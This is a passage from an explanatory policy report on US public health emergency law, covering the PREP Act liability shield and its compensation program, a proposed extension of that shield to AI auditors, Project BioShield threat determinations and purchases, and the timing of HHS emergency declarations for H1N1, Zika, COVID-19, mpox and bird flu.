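| Means of distribution | Only for voluntary use under an approved investigational new drug application |
| Period | Until 18 July 2026, plus one month to return or dispose of the drug |

An investigational new drug application is a request to the FDA to test an unapproved drug in people. Kennedy's condition therefore kept the FDA in control of any use, and patients could refuse the drug. According to his notice, the FDA had not yet authorized any antiviral for this disease, even for investigational use, so the shield would apparently not have covered anything until the agency authorized one.

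The declaration did not restrict the passengers. When one woman indicated she planned to leave the Nebraska facility where they were staying, the CDC used its separate quarantine power to issue orders for her and one other passenger.

HHS stopped monitoring the passengers on 21 June, with no positive cases in the United States. In its press release, the department credited the declaration with supporting the response and speeding up research, but it did not mention whether anyone had taken favipiravir. If nobody did, the declaration made no practical difference to patients. They would also have kept their right to sue, because only people who take a product can lose the right to sue over its effects.

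### How the COVID-19 declaration grew

The COVID-19 declaration has protected companies since February 2020 and will run until the end of 2029. The Secretary has amended it twelve times. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the first amendment, in April 2020, added respirators after Congress changed the law to allow it. The second, in June, clarified that the protection covered any qualifying product that might limit the harm from the pandemic.

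Later amendments moved further from the original purpose. The third, in August 2020, protected pharmacists who gave children routine vaccines against diseases other than COVID-19. The fourth added health workers who ordered or administered products across state lines through telehealth. Because a declaration overrides conflicting state law, HHS also used these amendments to let people give vaccines even if state licensing rules would have barred them. Malone's *The PREP Act* calls this federal overreach. Malone is a prominent critic of the COVID-19 vaccines, but his complaint has some merit, since states normally decide who may practice medicine.

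The fourth amendment also claimed that the shield could apply when someone did *not* receive a product, for example because it was in short supply, according to the Congressional Research Service. That reading is hard to reconcile with the law, which protects against claims for losses from a product's "administration" or "use". There is a reasonable case for protecting a hospital that must choose which patients get its last doses. But the same reading could also protect a nursing home that carelessly failed to give residents a treatment it had in stock, and Congress did not clearly choose that result.

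Kyrylenko (2026) pointed out in *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* that the shield has outlasted the Section 319 emergency and that HHS left it in place when it moved to end the EUA declarations. The law allows this because a credible risk of a future emergency is enough to justify the shield, and the Secretary chooses when it ends.

Kennedy could end the protection for future doses by publishing an amendment. In September 2024, before he became Secretary, he endorsed a bill that would have removed COVID-19 vaccines from the PREP Act, according to Malone News' *Kennedy Can End Big Pharma’s COVID Immunity With a Signature*. Two years later, he had not published one. His Andes declaration is more consistent with his support for the bill, because it covered an experimental drug for a few people and expired within months.

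### How many injured people are paid?

By 1 June 2026, the CICP had paid 90 of the 14,760 claims it had received. The table shows what happened to all 14,760, based on HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026).

| Status | Claims |
|---|---|
| Waiting for a decision | 6,756 |
| Denied: medical records not submitted | 3,081 |
| Denied: filed too late | 2,673 |
| Denied: proof insufficient, or no qualifying injury | 1,682 |
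| Denied: product not covered or not specified | 419 |
| Found eligible | 149 |

HRSA found 149 claims eligible, fewer than 2 percent of those it had decided. It had paid 90 of them, was still working out the benefits for 45, and found no expenses to reimburse for 14. COVID-19 products account for 14,152 of the claims and 60 of the payments.

These figures don't show how often HRSA turns away people whom a product injured. With hundreds of millions of vaccinations, many people will fall ill soon after one by coincidence, and some will apply for compensation. But HRSA made almost three-quarters of its denials because of missing records or late filing, without deciding whether the product had caused the injury. Of the claims it decided on the medical evidence, about 8 percent succeeded.

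The one-year deadline is especially hard to defend for a new product. Doctors may take more than a year to recognize a rare side effect, and the deadline runs from the day the person received the product, not the day they learned what made them ill.

The program was also far too small for a pandemic. It received 491 claims in its first decade and 13,333 in response to COVID-19, according to GAO. By February 2023, two years after mass vaccination began, HRSA had not paid any COVID-19 claims, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2023). Between June 2024 and June 2026, HRSA decided about 4,500 claims, more than in all previous years combined, but found only 57 eligible.

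Erica Samp's case involves the missing injury table. She received two doses of Moderna's vaccine in 2021 and reported serious illness afterwards, including a brain disorder. She applied within the deadline, and HRSA denied her claim in 2024 for lack of evidence that the vaccine caused her illness. On 19 May 2026 she sued Kennedy to force HHS to publish a table for COVID-19 products. Malone News reports that HHS has started work on one and that the court has paused the case in the meantime.

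Her demand seems reasonable whether or not the vaccine caused her illness, because under the law the Secretary "shall" establish a table. A table would most directly help people whose claims failed for lack of proof, which account for a fifth of the COVID-19 denials. It would not help an applicant whose medical records never reach HRSA.

### Would companies supply the products anyway?

Defenders of the shield argue that companies would not supply barely tested products without it. Congress also limited lawsuits over ordinary vaccines, through a separate program, because it feared that the lawsuits would cause shortages, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The fear had some basis, because in 1976 insurers refused to cover the makers of a new swine flu vaccine, and the companies held back supplies until Congress made the federal government liable for injuries instead.

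The argument is convincing for favipiravir. A company could expect to treat at most a few people exposed on one ship, so a single successful lawsuit could cost the company far more than it earned from the drug. Nobody had good data on how the drug would affect patients with Andes virus, which would have made the risk hard to insure.

The case for the shield is much weaker for an established COVID-19 vaccine in 2026. Manufacturers have sold these vaccines for years, know far more about their side effects, and can price in the cost of lawsuits as they do for other medicines. The shield made sense in 2020, and the Secretary could have narrowed it as the evidence improved, but the law does not require the Secretary to reconsider it.

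The need to encourage companies to supply products also doesn't justify the compensation program's poor record. Immunity encourages companies because they won't have to pay for injuries, whether or not the government does. Congress could keep the immunity and still give injured people more time to apply and an easier standard of proof. The public, which benefits when companies supply products quickly, would then bear more of the cost of the injuries.

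### The same rule for AI auditors

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, would borrow the PREP Act's liability rule to protect AI auditors rather than manufacturers. Section 5(q) of the July 2026 text covers "independent verification organizations", private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department that would assess whether the largest AI developers had reduced catastrophic risks to an acceptable level. The bill defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

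If such a disaster happened, nobody could sue an auditor over it if the auditor was licensed when it assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct, which the bill defines by citing the PREP Act. The bill also requires clear and convincing evidence and delays access to the auditor's documents. An auditor that had followed all its legal obligations and the government's recommendations could not be guilty of willful misconduct.

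The clause does not protect developers, so if a model caused a disaster, it would not stop victims from suing the company that built the model. By contrast, the company that makes the product is one of the main beneficiaries of the PREP Act.

The auditor's protection would also be permanent. The PREP Act protects a drug company only after the Secretary has found a threat and published a declaration, and only for the period the Secretary sets. An auditor's license would protect it without any finding of danger. The clause does not create a compensation program, so injured people would have to rely on what they could recover from the developer or others.

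There is a good case for giving auditors some protection, because the claims after a disaster could run to billions of dollars, far more than an auditor's fee. Few organizations would accept that risk, and those that did might choose only the safest clients or fail to find insurance. Auditors would still have a reason to be careful. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would revoke an auditor's license if models it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless the auditor had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

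But the PREP Act's definition fits auditors badly. Suppose an AI system carried out a cyberattack that caused $2 billion in damage and injured nobody. The victims could recover nothing from the auditor, even if the auditor had deliberately falsified its report, because the exception covers only death and serious physical injury. The definition also allows HHS to narrow the meaning of willful misconduct by regulation, so the bill, read literally, would let the health secretary reduce AI auditors' liability, which its drafters almost certainly did not intend.

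The requirement that harm be "highly probable" to exceed the benefit is a more serious problem. An auditor might learn that a model had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and conceal that finding. The risk would be enormous, but the model would still probably do more good than harm, so on a literal reading the auditor would not have committed willful misconduct. Congress could avoid the problem by making auditors liable when they knowingly misstate or conceal what they found.

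## How does the government certify a threat before any attack?

The Secretary of Homeland Security certifies a threat in advance by making a material threat determination, a finding that a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agent threatens the US population enough to affect national security. The finding lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services spend money from a reserved fund on drugs and vaccines against the agent.

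Congress created these determinations in the Project BioShield Act of July 2004 to encourage companies to develop treatments for diseases such as anthrax and smallpox. The government wanted these treatments after the attacks of 2001, but companies saw little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on medicines that might never have a buyer. The Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act* explains that the government can now promise to buy a product up to ten years before it is ready. A company then knows the minimum it will earn if the product works.

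### From finding to purchase

The U.S. Code divides the work between two departments.

| Decision | Who makes it | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Is the agent a material threat? | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting HHS | Assess current and emerging threats continually and decide which agents meet the threshold |
| Does the public need a countermeasure? | HHS Secretary | Assess what exposure to the agent would do to public health |
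| Which products would help? | HHS Secretary, after consulting Homeland Security | Assess whether suitable products are available |
| Should the stockpile include a particular product? | HHS Secretary, after consulting Homeland Security | Work out the quantity needed, whether companies can deliver it within ten years, and whether it lacks a significant commercial market |
| On what terms? | HHS Secretary, through the head of BARDA | Negotiate the contract and notify Congress of the decision to use the fund |

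Until December 2016, the President also had to approve each purchase. Since then, the President has had a formal role only if the two Secretaries want to issue a public call for a product that companies have not developed or cannot yet supply.

Under Section 319, the official who determines that an emergency exists also gains the resulting powers. Here, the Secretary of Homeland Security decides which agents count as material threats, while the HHS Secretary controls spending from the fund. This separation makes it harder for one department to justify its own budget by exaggerating a threat, though it is limited because both secretaries serve the same President.

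The law does not define a material threat or specify how likely an attack must be. A determination has no expiry date. The two Secretaries must promptly tell Congress about each new determination. Since 2019, the law has also required them to send Congress the full current list every year.

HHS can buy a product that the FDA has not approved, as long as the data reasonably suggest that it will qualify for approval within ten years.

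### Evidence from imagined attacks

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) starts with a classified report called a material threat assessment, according to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011). Intelligence officials describe plausible attacks by terrorists seeking to cause as many casualties as possible. Analysts then estimate how many people each attack would expose to the agent, and at what doses. DHS had assessed 17 agents or classes of agents by June 2011 and found that 14 were material threats.

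The law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to use all relevant information they are entitled to see, no matter how secret. For these agents, that information includes intelligence on whether an enemy could acquire the agent, turn it into a weapon and spread it.

HHS uses the exposure estimates to model how many people would fall ill, need hospital care or die. Its experts consider how much of the agent causes infection, how soon symptoms appear, and how long it would take to detect the attack and hand out medicine. Some models also account for differences in weight and lung function by sex and age. The results help HHS decide which products it needs, how many doses to buy and how quickly patients must receive them.

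HHS pointed out in its reply to GAO that a material threat assessment does not estimate how likely anyone is to use the agent. DHS estimates that likelihood in a separate series of terrorism risk assessments, which draw on millions of hypothetical attacks.

Leaving out probability can change which agent looks worse. Suppose an attack with agent A would expose a million people and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year, while an attack with agent B would expose 50,000 people and has a 1 in 100 chance. Agent A looks 20 times worse in a scenario that assumes the attack happens, but the expected number of people exposed each year is 100 for agent A and 500 for agent B.

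One can reasonably argue for ignoring probability at this stage, because nobody has good data on how often terrorists will use smallpox, and an enemy might choose an agent because the government had dismissed it as unlikely. Severe potential harm is therefore a good reason to investigate an agent, but a much weaker guide to dividing a limited budget between agents. HHS would need DHS's separate estimates of likelihood to divide the budget well.

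The public can see the names of the agents and many details of the contracts, but not the attack scenarios. HHS must publish its assessments of which products are available, though it may withhold anything that would reveal weaknesses in the country's defenses. Federal agencies must refuse requests for the stockpile's location and for details of its contents that could compromise national security.

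Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a detailed plan for a mass-casualty attack would help an attacker. But the secrecy also prevents outside scientists from checking whether DHS has chosen realistic scenarios. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can check this, at least in principle, since it has obtained and reviewed the classified assessments.

### The agents on the list

DHS does not seem to publish a dated history of its determinations, but lists from different years show roughly when the agents appeared.

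| When the public record shows the finding | Agents |
|---|---|
| Among the earliest determinations | Anthrax, smallpox, botulinum toxin, radiological and nuclear devices |
| By June 2011 | Drug-resistant anthrax, glanders, melioidosis, Ebola, Marburg, Junin virus, tularemia, typhus, plague |
| By June 2014 | Volatile nerve agents, hydrogen cyanide, cyanide salts |
| Since then | SARS-related coronaviruses, vesicants (chemicals that blister the skin), opioids and other drugs used as weapons |

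The first row comes from The Pink Sheet's *BioShield Starts Process For Countermeasure Acquisition For Four Bioterror Threats*, and the last from ASPR's *PHEMCE Priority Threats*. PHEMCE, the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, is the group of federal agencies that plans which countermeasures to develop and buy. Each date is only the latest possible one. For example, HHS was already planning for volatile nerve agents in April 2007 (Federal Register, 2007).

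The biological part of the list has barely changed. It had 12 entries in 2011 and has 12 today, because DHS added the coronaviruses while Junin virus, which causes a hemorrhagic fever, disappeared from the list. The list may have changed so little because officials rarely revisit old findings, or because the findings are still right, since anthrax is no less deadly than it was in 2004. The removal of Junin virus at least shows that a finding can end, but ASPR does not explain why this one did.

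### The reserved fund

Congress provided $5.593 billion in advance for purchases in fiscal years 2004 to 2013. Drug development takes years, so a company needs to know that the government will still have the money when the product is ready. By contrast, Congress left the Public Health Emergency Fund almost empty.

Congress canceled or moved $2.291 billion of the money, about 41 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service. Most of this, $1.825 billion, went to BARDA to help companies develop products at an earlier stage, while $304 million went to basic research and $137 million to pandemic flu. HHS committed the remaining $3.3 billion of the original money to purchases.

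About three-quarters of the purchases were for anthrax and smallpox. HHS also bought products against botulinum toxin, nerve agents, and radiological and nuclear threats, but none specifically against Ebola, plague or several other agents on the list. A determination allows HHS to use the fund but does not guarantee that it will find a product worth buying.

Since 2014 Congress has funded Project BioShield in smaller amounts. The program received $255 million in fiscal year 2014 and $850 million in 2026. The administration has requested $725 million for 2027, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026).

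### Anthrax, from finding to stockpile

DHS must have made its anthrax determination by 4 November 2004, because HHS announced the first BioShield contract that day and could not have started the purchase without that determination. HHS promised VaxGen, a small company, $879 million to deliver 75 million doses of a new type of anthrax vaccine within three years. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* put all the early awards at about $2.3 billion, so HHS had committed more than a third of that money to one unfinished product.

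VaxGen missed a contract milestone, and HHS terminated the contract in 2006. The financial risk to the government was fairly small. At the time, HHS could pay at most 10 percent of a contract before delivery, or about $88 million in this case. A company that failed to perform had to repay the advance. But the country lost about two years and still did not have the new vaccine.

In December 2006 Congress allowed HHS to pay a company 5 percent of its contract each time it reaches a specified milestone, as long as advance payments do not exceed half the total. The company keeps these payments even if the product later fails. This helps small companies survive years of development, but the government loses more when a project fails.

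HHS eventually spent $1.454 billion of the fund on other anthrax products:

- $700 million for 29 million doses of the existing vaccine, from Emergent BioSolutions
- $530 million for 125,000 doses of raxibacumab, an antibody treatment
- $224 million for anthrax immune globulin, another treatment made from antibodies.

The anthrax vaccine cost about $24 a dose, and the treatment raxibacumab cost about $4,240. HHS had to decide how to divide its spending between protecting many people cheaply and treating a smaller number who were already ill. It produced four modeling reports on anthrax, which covered topics such as the cost and effectiveness of products and different ways to use the vaccine.

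The government has to keep spending after it buys the products, because medicines expire and have to be replaced. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) estimates that the stockpile needs $8.2 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. The stockpile would receive only about $4 billion if funding stayed at the level proposed for 2026. ASPR warns that the country could lose products that have no other buyers, along with the money it spent developing them.

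The agencies that would receive the money made these estimates without accounting for competing priorities. But even if the true need is much smaller, a government that wants to be ready for anthrax has to keep paying for as long as the threat lasts. The original $5.6 billion was for ten years, but the determination has no end date.

### What the auditors found

In 2011, GAO mainly criticized DHS for having no written procedures for its material threat assessments. DHS had used at least four different processes for the 17 assessments. In some cases it discussed the scenario with HHS and held two workshops with other agencies, one on the approach and one on the draft. In one case it did neither. Officials said they sometimes skipped workshops to save on travel.

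The inconsistency affected HHS, which had to base its purchases on scenarios it had often done little to shape. In 2008 HHS refused to sign an agreement on how the two departments would issue statements about material threats, partly because it wanted more say over the assumptions and data. The departments still had not settled the dispute three years later.

In 2010 DHS started a new smallpox assessment at HHS's request, and it had not finished by May 2011. HHS officials said they were much more involved this time, but they had no assurance that DHS would work the same way again. Such delays matter less than they would in an outbreak, but HHS cannot start buying products for a newly recognized threat until DHS makes its finding.

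DHS accepted the criticism and planned to write procedures by June 2012, nine months later than it had first told the auditors. It defended the assessments as its best judgment based on current science and warned users to keep the assessments' limits in mind. HHS also lacked written procedures for its models. Officials said this was because their methods kept improving and each agent was different. The auditors replied, reasonably, that written procedures could allow for both changing methods and differences between agents.

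GAO's later review, *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), examined whether anyone used the results. DHS had spent at least $70 million since 2004 on more than 20 assessments, including its separate estimates of terrorism risk. They directly informed only 2 of the 12 DHS response plans GAO identified. The planners who used them considered them more accurate than DHS's earlier assumptions, so the assessments seem to have had some value that other planners missed.

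Neither review claimed that the attack scenarios were exaggerated. But DHS asks intelligence officials to describe attacks designed to cause mass casualties, so the scenarios will tend to be much worse than a typical attack. They are useful for deciding the most the country might need, but misleading if officials treat them as forecasts.

### Why natural outbreaks fit badly

The law works best for agents that DHS can name in advance and that an enemy might use deliberately. It suits natural outbreaks less well, because they often involve a new virus or an unexpected strain of an old one. Pandemic flu is not on the list of material threats, even though it is the largest single item in ASPR's estimate of what the country needs. Congress pays for flu preparations through a separate part of the budget.

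The coronavirus entry includes the virus that causes COVID-19, so its current form cannot predate the pandemic. Andes virus, which reached the cruise ship M/V Hondius in 2026, is not a designated material threat and does not belong to any of the virus families that ASPR lists as priorities for new diseases.

Some preparations for an attack have helped with natural outbreaks anyway. HHS used the fund to buy 24 million doses of a smallpox vaccine for people who could not safely take the older one, and that newer vaccine became the main US vaccine against mpox in 2022. HHS might also be able to use the fund for a natural disease once the FDA has authorized a product for emergency use. The Congressional Research Service describes BioShield contracts as available only for material threats, but the statute's definition of an eligible product, read literally, also covers anything with an emergency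 use authorization.

HHS has also moved towards products that work against many threats, such as antivirals that treat several kinds of virus. These products and work on emerging diseases account for about 65 percent of the needs in ASPR's budget. This seems a better way to prepare for unexpected threats than adding names to a list, though such antivirals may be harder to develop than a drug for one virus.

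Congress requires ASPR to update that budget every March, but the previous edition came out in March 2024 and the latest in July 2026. Recognizing a natural threat does little good if the government doesn't pay to prepare for it, and CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* notes that the latest edition appeared while critics were attacking deep cuts to preparedness.

### The cost of being wrong

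A material threat finding does not itself restrict anyone, but if DHS makes one wrongly, HHS may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on medicine that expires in a warehouse. That would leave less money for other threats, so the mistake could eventually lead to deaths.

It is reasonable for the government to act on a secret scenario with no estimate of probability, because if it waited for better evidence, that evidence might be an attack, and it would be too late to develop a vaccine. A similar finding that an AI model could help someone disable a power grid might justify spending on better defenses before anyone tried. But an order to shut down the model would need evidence that the company could see and challenge.

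## Were the declarations for H1N1, Zika, COVID-19 and mpox made at the right time?

HHS declared emergencies for H1N1 flu and COVID-19 one day after the World Health Organization (WHO) did, for mpox 12 days after, and for Zika more than six months after. Critics accused health authorities of overreacting to H1N1 and of moving too slowly on the other three diseases. The complaints about delay were often justified, but declaring an emergency earlier would usually have achieved little, because the worst delays came from decisions that did not depend on a declaration.

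### The four timelines

The WHO separately declares a "public health emergency of international concern" when a disease may spread across borders and require a coordinated response. HHS does not have to follow the WHO, but the date of the WHO's declaration is a useful comparison.

| | H1N1 | Zika | COVID-19 | Mpox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | 15 April 2009 | November 2015 | 31 December 2019 | Early May 2022 |
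| WHO emergency | 25 April 2009 | 1 February 2016 | 30 January 2020 | 23 July 2022 |
| HHS declaration | 26 April 2009 | 12 August 2016, Puerto Rico only | 31 January 2020 | 4 August 2022 |
| Presidential declaration | 23 October 2009 | None | 13 March 2020 | None |
| Known US cases when HHS declared | 20 | 10,690 in Puerto Rico | Fewer than 10 | More than 6,600 |
| Known US deaths when HHS declared | 0 | At least 1 | 0 | 0 |
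| Time from first warning to HHS declaration | 11 days | About 9 months | 31 days | About 3 months |
| Time from WHO to HHS declaration | 1 day | 193 days | 1 day | 12 days |

Choosing the first warning involves some judgment. For H1N1, it is the day the CDC identified the new virus in a patient in California, and for Zika, the month health officials first recognized local spread in Puerto Rico. For COVID-19, it is the day the WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, and for mpox, when Britain began to report cases. The case counts include only detected infections, a serious limitation for COVID-19 because hardly anyone in the United States could get a test in January 2020.

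### H1N1: was it an overreaction?

Acting Secretary Charles Johnson declared an emergency for H1N1 when the United States had 20 confirmed cases and no deaths. HHS (2009) presented this as a precaution that gave officials flexibility "while we learn more about the virus". The department compared it to recent declarations for flooding in North Dakota and the presidential inauguration.

HHS also needed the declaration immediately so that it could authorize laboratory tests and antiviral drugs for the new flu. In 2009 the public health route to an emergency use authorization (EUA) still required a Section 319 declaration. Johnson (2009) declared that the virus "affects or has significant potential to affect national security", wording that Section 319 does not require but the law on EUAs did at the time. The authorizations eventually covered protective masks as well, according to HHS's *Determination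 and Declarations Regarding Emergency Use* (2009). If Johnson had waited until the disease was better understood, the FDA would have had to delay authorizing tests that would help researchers understand it.

Most of the charges of overreaction concerned the WHO, which declared H1N1 a pandemic in June 2009. Wolfgang Wodarg, a German doctor who sat in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, called it a "false pandemic" and accused drug companies of influencing the decision. In June 2010 the Assembly adopted a report in which the British politician Paul Flynn complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. WHO officials replied that the pandemic was real and that companies had not influenced them.

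Both sides can cite the H1N1 death toll. The CDC later estimated that the virus killed about 12,500 Americans in its first year, which is within the range for ordinary flu seasons. But most of those who died were under 65, while seasonal flu mainly kills older people. And when the emergency was declared in April 2009, nobody knew how deadly the virus would be.

The HHS declaration is easy to defend even if the critics were right about the pandemic. It did not close schools or buy vaccine. The CDC advised schools with cases to close for up to two weeks and dropped the advice within days, but it didn't need a declaration to give it. By the autumn, Americans were complaining that there was too little vaccine. GAO found that all levels of government lost credibility when the first supplies fell short of what HHS had led people to expect.

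President Obama declared a national emergency on 23 October, 180 days after Johnson's declaration, when the autumn wave was near its peak. Its main purpose was to allow Section 1135 waivers for crowded hospitals. Hospitals had little use for the waivers in April, so it made sense to issue the two declarations at different times.

### Zika: six months behind the WHO

Secretary Sylvia Burwell declared the Zika emergency when the virus was already spreading fast in Puerto Rico. Medical Xpress' *US declares Zika public health emergency in Puerto Rico* (2016) reported 10,690 people infected there, including 1,035 pregnant women, with more than 1,900 of the cases coming in the previous week. The New York Times noted that the declaration came more than six months after the WHO's and said it was unclear whether it would have much effect, according to KFF Health News' *U.S. Declares Public Health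 Emergency In Puerto Rico Over Zika*.

She had good reason to limit the declaration to one territory. The mainland had reported about 2,000 infections, mostly in travelers, and mosquitoes were known to be spreading the virus in only one neighborhood in Florida, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Zika Outbreak Is Declared a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico*. A national declaration would have relaxed rules in places with no local outbreak.

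The delay in declaring the Zika emergency is harder to justify. HHS said it was acting at the request of Puerto Rico's governor, Alejandro García Padilla (Infection Control Today, *HHS Declares a Public Health Emergency in Puerto Rico*, 2016). But Section 319 doesn't require a request, so Burwell could have acted without waiting for one.

HHS said the declaration would let Puerto Rico move federally funded health workers to the Zika response and use federal job grants to hire and train unemployed people for mosquito control and public education. The grants normally require a presidential disaster declaration, but an emergency "of national significance" also qualifies if the head of a responsible agency has recognized it. Burwell (2016) used that phrase in her determination, presumably to make the grants available.

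Those workers would have been more useful in the spring. The CDC's director, Tom Frieden, described an "explosion" of cases in July, and by August mosquito control on the island had faltered. An earlier declaration could also have given pregnant women a clearer warning, one of HHS's stated purposes for the declaration. But it would not have brought tests any sooner, because Burwell had made a separate EUA finding in February, and it would not have ended the fight in Congress over funding. The late declaration probably did some harm, though much less than the seven-month wait for funding.

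### COVID-19: an early declaration and a lost month

Secretary Azar declared an emergency for COVID-19 a month after the first warning from Wuhan. He said the risk to Americans "remains low", according to HSToday's *HHS Declares Public Health Emergency for United States for 2019 Novel Coronavirus*. The main practical change he announced was to let health departments ask to reassign federally funded staff.

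In February, the country needed tests more than anything else. The FDA authorized the CDC's test on 4 February, the same day Azar made the separate finding that an EUA requires. The CDC sent kits to state and local laboratories, but many could not get them to work. By the end of the month, only eight public health laboratories were using the test, according to RAPS (2020).

Almost all testing therefore went through the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta until early March, according to *Early Development and Regulation of Diagnostic Testing for COVID-19* (Sarata, 2021). An internal HHS investigation concluded that the kits were probably contaminated during production and that time pressure may have weakened quality checks.

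Hospitals, universities and companies could have developed their own tests, but the FDA initially required an emergency use authorization before they could use them. On 29 February it began letting qualified laboratories use tests they had validated themselves while they applied for authorization. Scientists complained that the earlier rules had held private laboratories back, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020).

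Laboratories faced stricter rules in the emergency than they were used to, just when the country most needed them to move quickly. The FDA claims authority over tests that a laboratory develops for its own use, but in ordinary times it has mostly chosen not to enforce its rules on them, as Sarata explains. During the emergency, laboratories needed an EUA for these tests. Dark Daily, a trade publication for laboratories, blamed this requirement on the declaration of 31 January, but EUAs for COVID-19 tests rested on the finding of 4 February.

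The FDA replied that its emergency authority "is not a barrier to test availability" and that it could often finish a review in a day. That reply is convincing for a company that would otherwise have needed full approval, but weak for a hospital laboratory that would normally have faced no review. The CDC said in April that its test was by then accurate, reliable and in use in every state.

The HHS Office of Inspector General put much of the blame on planning in *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022). The FDA had expected the CDC's test to meet the country's early needs, and it had little contact with the laboratories using that test, so it was slow to realize how few people they could test. The office also found that the looser rules let some problematic tests onto the market, and the FDA had to take further action against them. The FDA could have allowed private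 tests sooner, but with some loss of accuracy.

An earlier Section 319 declaration would not have saved any of this time. HHS had made both findings by 4 February, and another 25 days passed before the FDA changed its policy. The early declaration may have given a false impression that the government had the problem under control.

Trump declared a national emergency 42 days after Azar declared a public health emergency, but the delay seems to have done less harm than the testing failure. Few hospitals were full in February, and HHS later backdated the Medicare waivers to 1 March. An earlier national emergency could not have fixed the CDC's faulty test kits, though it might have made the public take the virus more seriously.

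### Mpox: what would an earlier declaration have changed?

Secretary Xavier Becerra declared the mpox emergency 78 days after the first US case. By then many people had demanded it. Fifty House Democrats, supported by groups such as PrEP4All and the Human Rights Campaign, had written to President Biden in July, according to Government Executive's *There's No Decision Yet on Whether to Declare a Public Health Emergency* (2022). The epidemiologist Eric Feigl-Ding said the outbreak was "spiraling out of control". Maloney (2022), who chaired the House oversight committee, urged Becerra to act "immediately" so that patients could get vaccines, tests and treatment.

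The law professors Hodge and Gostin (2022), in *How a National Emergency Can Bring the Monkeypox Outbreak Under Control*, welcomed the declaration but called the government's early efforts "moribund". Roll Call's *Health officials seek monkeypox vaccines, urge health emergency* (2022) reported that clinics were rationing vaccine and that some patients had gone to Canada for it.

In late July Becerra replied that HHS declares emergencies "based on the data and the science, not on our worries". The Washington Times reported that his department was also mindful that mpox had not killed anyone in the United States. The lack of deaths was a weak reason to wait, because Section 319 does not mention deaths and HHS had declared emergencies for H1N1 and COVID-19 before any known death in the country.

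His critics, however, expected too much from a declaration. The table compares what they wanted with what the law required.

| Goal | Did it require a Section 319 declaration? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| More vaccine | No | Doses the government had bought were waiting in Denmark for an FDA inspection |
| Smaller doses, to stretch the supply | No, but it required a separate EUA finding | HHS did not make that finding until 9 August |
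| Easier testing | No | At first only certain public health laboratories could test |
| Easier access to the antiviral TPOXX | No | Doctors had to complete a lot of paperwork for the CDC |
| More money | For some sources | The main emergency fund was almost empty |
| Faster hiring | For some appointments | Ordinary rules on competition for federal jobs |
| Better data | No, but some health departments insisted on one | Those departments would not sign agreements with the CDC |

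The vaccine shortage was the most serious problem. When the first US case appeared, the national stockpile had 2,400 doses of Jynneos, the main mpox vaccine, according to GAO. The government owned more than another 1.1 million doses, but they were at the manufacturer's plant in Denmark and could not be shipped until the FDA had inspected the plant, Perrone (2022) reported for the Associated Press.

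HHS said it had brought the inspection forward from autumn to early July, according to CIDRAP's *Monkeypox epidemic control hinging on scarce vaccines*. States could start ordering 786,000 of these doses on 29 July, six days before the declaration. The FDA could have inspected the plant in May under its ordinary powers, which would probably have helped patients more than a declaration that month.

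On 9 August, the FDA also authorized a way to get up to five doses of Jynneos from one. Injecting the vaccine into the skin uses 0.1 milliliters, while the normal injection beneath the skin uses 0.5. The authorization came soon after the Section 319 declaration but did not legally depend on it, so HHS could have done this weeks earlier if it had the evidence. Some health departments then struggled to use the new method because the government did not supply the special needles and syringes.

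Testing had begun to improve before the declaration. Doctors at first had to consult a state epidemiologist, which could take several days, according to The Independent's *‘January 2020 all over again’*. In June the CDC brought in five commercial laboratories, and Hodge and Gostin credit this with an almost tenfold rise in weekly testing. HHS officials told GAO that the country had enough testing capacity overall that month, though patients in some areas still struggled to get tested.

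Maloney expected a declaration to release "crucial emergency funds", but the Public Health Emergency Fund was almost empty, and HHS had already opened the CDC's reserve fund in June. The declaration did help a little with funding. HHS then told health departments that they could spend some of their COVID-19 grants on mpox work if they did it alongside COVID-19 work. Other federal awards arrived only in December and January, four to five months after infections peaked.

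The mpox declaration had its clearest effect on data collection. HHS (2022) reported that 51 states and other jurisdictions had already agreed to share vaccination data with the CDC. CDC officials told GAO that a few others had refused to sign without a federal emergency declaration, even though the CDC did not legally need one to collect the data. The declaration also let Medicare officials collect data on tests and hospital stays. If Becerra had declared the emergency in June, the government would have known more about where to send its scarce vaccine.

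New cases averaged 460 a day at the time of the mpox declaration and had fallen by nearly half by mid-September, according to PharmaVoice. This is weak evidence that the declaration worked, because cases peaked in early August and whatever turned the outbreak around had probably started before then. HHS had shipped 266,000 doses of vaccine in the week before the declaration. Local officials also told GAO that coordination improved once a White House team took charge in August, but Biden could have set up that team earlier, without a declaration.

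### Bird flu: no declaration

HHS had not declared an emergency for H5N1 bird flu by 17 August 2026, according to ASPR's list of determinations. In March 2024 federal officials found the virus in American dairy cows, and within a year the CDC had counted 70 human cases and one death in the country. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, declared a state emergency in December 2024 to give agencies more flexibility over staff and contracts.

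The closest thing to an official reason for not declaring an emergency over H5N1 bird flu is the CDC's assessment that the risk to the general public was low. Most patients had caught the virus from cows or poultry, and the agency had found no spread from person to person. It ended its own emergency response in July 2025, when human cases had become rare.

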